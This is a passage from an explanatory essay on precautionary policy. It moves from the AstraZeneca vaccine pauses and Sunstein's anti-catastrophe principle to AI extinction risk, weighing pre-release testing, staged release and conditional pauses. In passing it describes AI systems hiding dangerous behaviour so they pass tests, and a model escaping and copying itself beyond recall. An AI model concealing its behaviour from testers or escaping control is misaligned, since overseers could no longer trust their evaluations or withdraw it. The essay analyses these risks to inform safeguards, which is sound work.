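Later that year, the physicist Davide Faranda and colleagues modelled the pauses in France and Italy and estimated that they would cause far more deaths than the clots, even under pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine. The pauses also damaged trust. The polling company YouGov found that the share of people who thought the vaccine was unsafe rose by 18 percentage points in France, to 61%, and by 15 points in Germany, to 55%.

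The pauses weren't needed to learn about the clots, because Britain kept vaccinating and collected much of the best evidence. Researchers at the University of Cambridge used it to compare the AstraZeneca vaccine's risks and benefits by age when few people were infected. Per 100,000 people in their twenties, the vaccine would cause 1.1 serious clots and prevent 0.8 admissions to intensive care over 16 weeks. For people in their sixties, it would cause 0.2 clots and prevent 14 admissions. Britain therefore offered young adults other vaccines and continued to give AstraZeneca's to older people. Denmark, which had few infections and other vaccines available, stopped using it altogether, which may also have been reasonable.

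### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle because they forbid every option. If a government must avoid every action that might cause serious harm, it can't approve a vaccine, because of the side effects, or withhold it, because of the disease.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposes a narrower rule, the anti-catastrophe principle, for cases where an outcome could be catastrophic and nobody can give it a reliable probability. Under this rule, regulators should identify the worst outcome each option could lead to and choose the option that avoids the worst of them. Sunstein adds that regulators should consider what the precautions cost, choose the cheapest ones that work, and check whether they create serious dangers of their own.

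The principle would not have justified a long pause for AstraZeneca's vaccine. Regulators could estimate the risk from clots within weeks, and the worst plausible outcome of using the vaccine was much less bad than the pandemic. The principle applies far better to extinction from AI, since no outcome could be much worse and estimates of its probability range from 0% to 100%.

If experts can give meaningful probabilities, Sunstein's principle isn't needed, because even a 1% risk to 8 billion people would justify a good deal of spending on precautions. If the estimates are worthless, the low ones can't show that precautions are unnecessary. People who disagree about the surveys can therefore still support moderately costly precautions.

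Precautions that require very large sacrifices are harder to justify. The precautionary principle sets no limit on how much to sacrifice, and it gives no clear answer when either taking a precaution or not taking it could lead to catastrophe. For example, Bostrom worries that a ban would push AI development into less careful countries.

### Tests, staged release and pauses

Delay is most useful when people use it to learn something that could change their decision. A developer who will release a model regardless of the test results gains nothing by testing it, and a pause without safety research mostly postpones the benefits.

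**Tests before release** can change decisions, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A pass is better evidence of safety when the tests catch a larger share of dangerous systems. Suppose 20 of every 100 new systems are dangerous and safe ones always pass. If the tests catch 90% of the dangerous systems, two dangerous and 80 safe systems pass, so a system that passes has about a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If the tests catch only half, the chance is about 11%. As with the tests in Bostrom's model, a pass means much less if a system can hide its behaviour.

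A long delay can be worthwhile if the tests really improve. Suppose, using invented figures, that each dangerous system has a one in ten chance of causing extinction once released. If the tests caught 90% of dangerous systems instead of half, the risk from releasing a system that passes would fall from about 1.1% to 0.24%, preventing about 69 million expected deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, so a delay of up to 13 months would save more lives than it lost, even if the system would prevent every one of those daily deaths. If it would prevent only a tenth of them, the delay could last about 11 years. Testers also need secure facilities, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

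**Staged release** means giving a system to a small group of users first and adding more if nothing goes wrong. Vaccines reach the public this way, and the method works well for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice or help with fraud. A company that gives a model to 30,000 people has a good chance of noticing a problem that affects one user in 10,000.

Staged release protects much less well against extinction. A system that could escape and copy itself might be nearly as dangerous with 1,000 users as with a billion. Staging also works only if the developer can withdraw the system. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, provided that the model hasn't escaped. It can't recall a model once anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so developers could reasonably leave the release of weights until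 the last stage.

**A conditional pause** stops development or release until developers meet a stated condition. For example, researchers could secretly train some models to deceive their users, and developers would have to wait to proceed with more powerful systems until independent testers had found at least 95% of the deceptive models. Developers would have a strong incentive to pay for better detection methods. A six-month pause with no condition might achieve nothing if researchers spent the time on other things.

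A pause could still lead to deaths, as the AstraZeneca pauses did, and the condition might be impossible to meet. But regulators could learn about the AstraZeneca vaccine's clotting risk from countries that kept vaccinating, because each new case harmed one person and left everyone else able to respond. If one country paused AI and others carried on, it would learn a lot from them about fraud, accidents and lost jobs, but it could not learn about extinction this way because its own people would die too.
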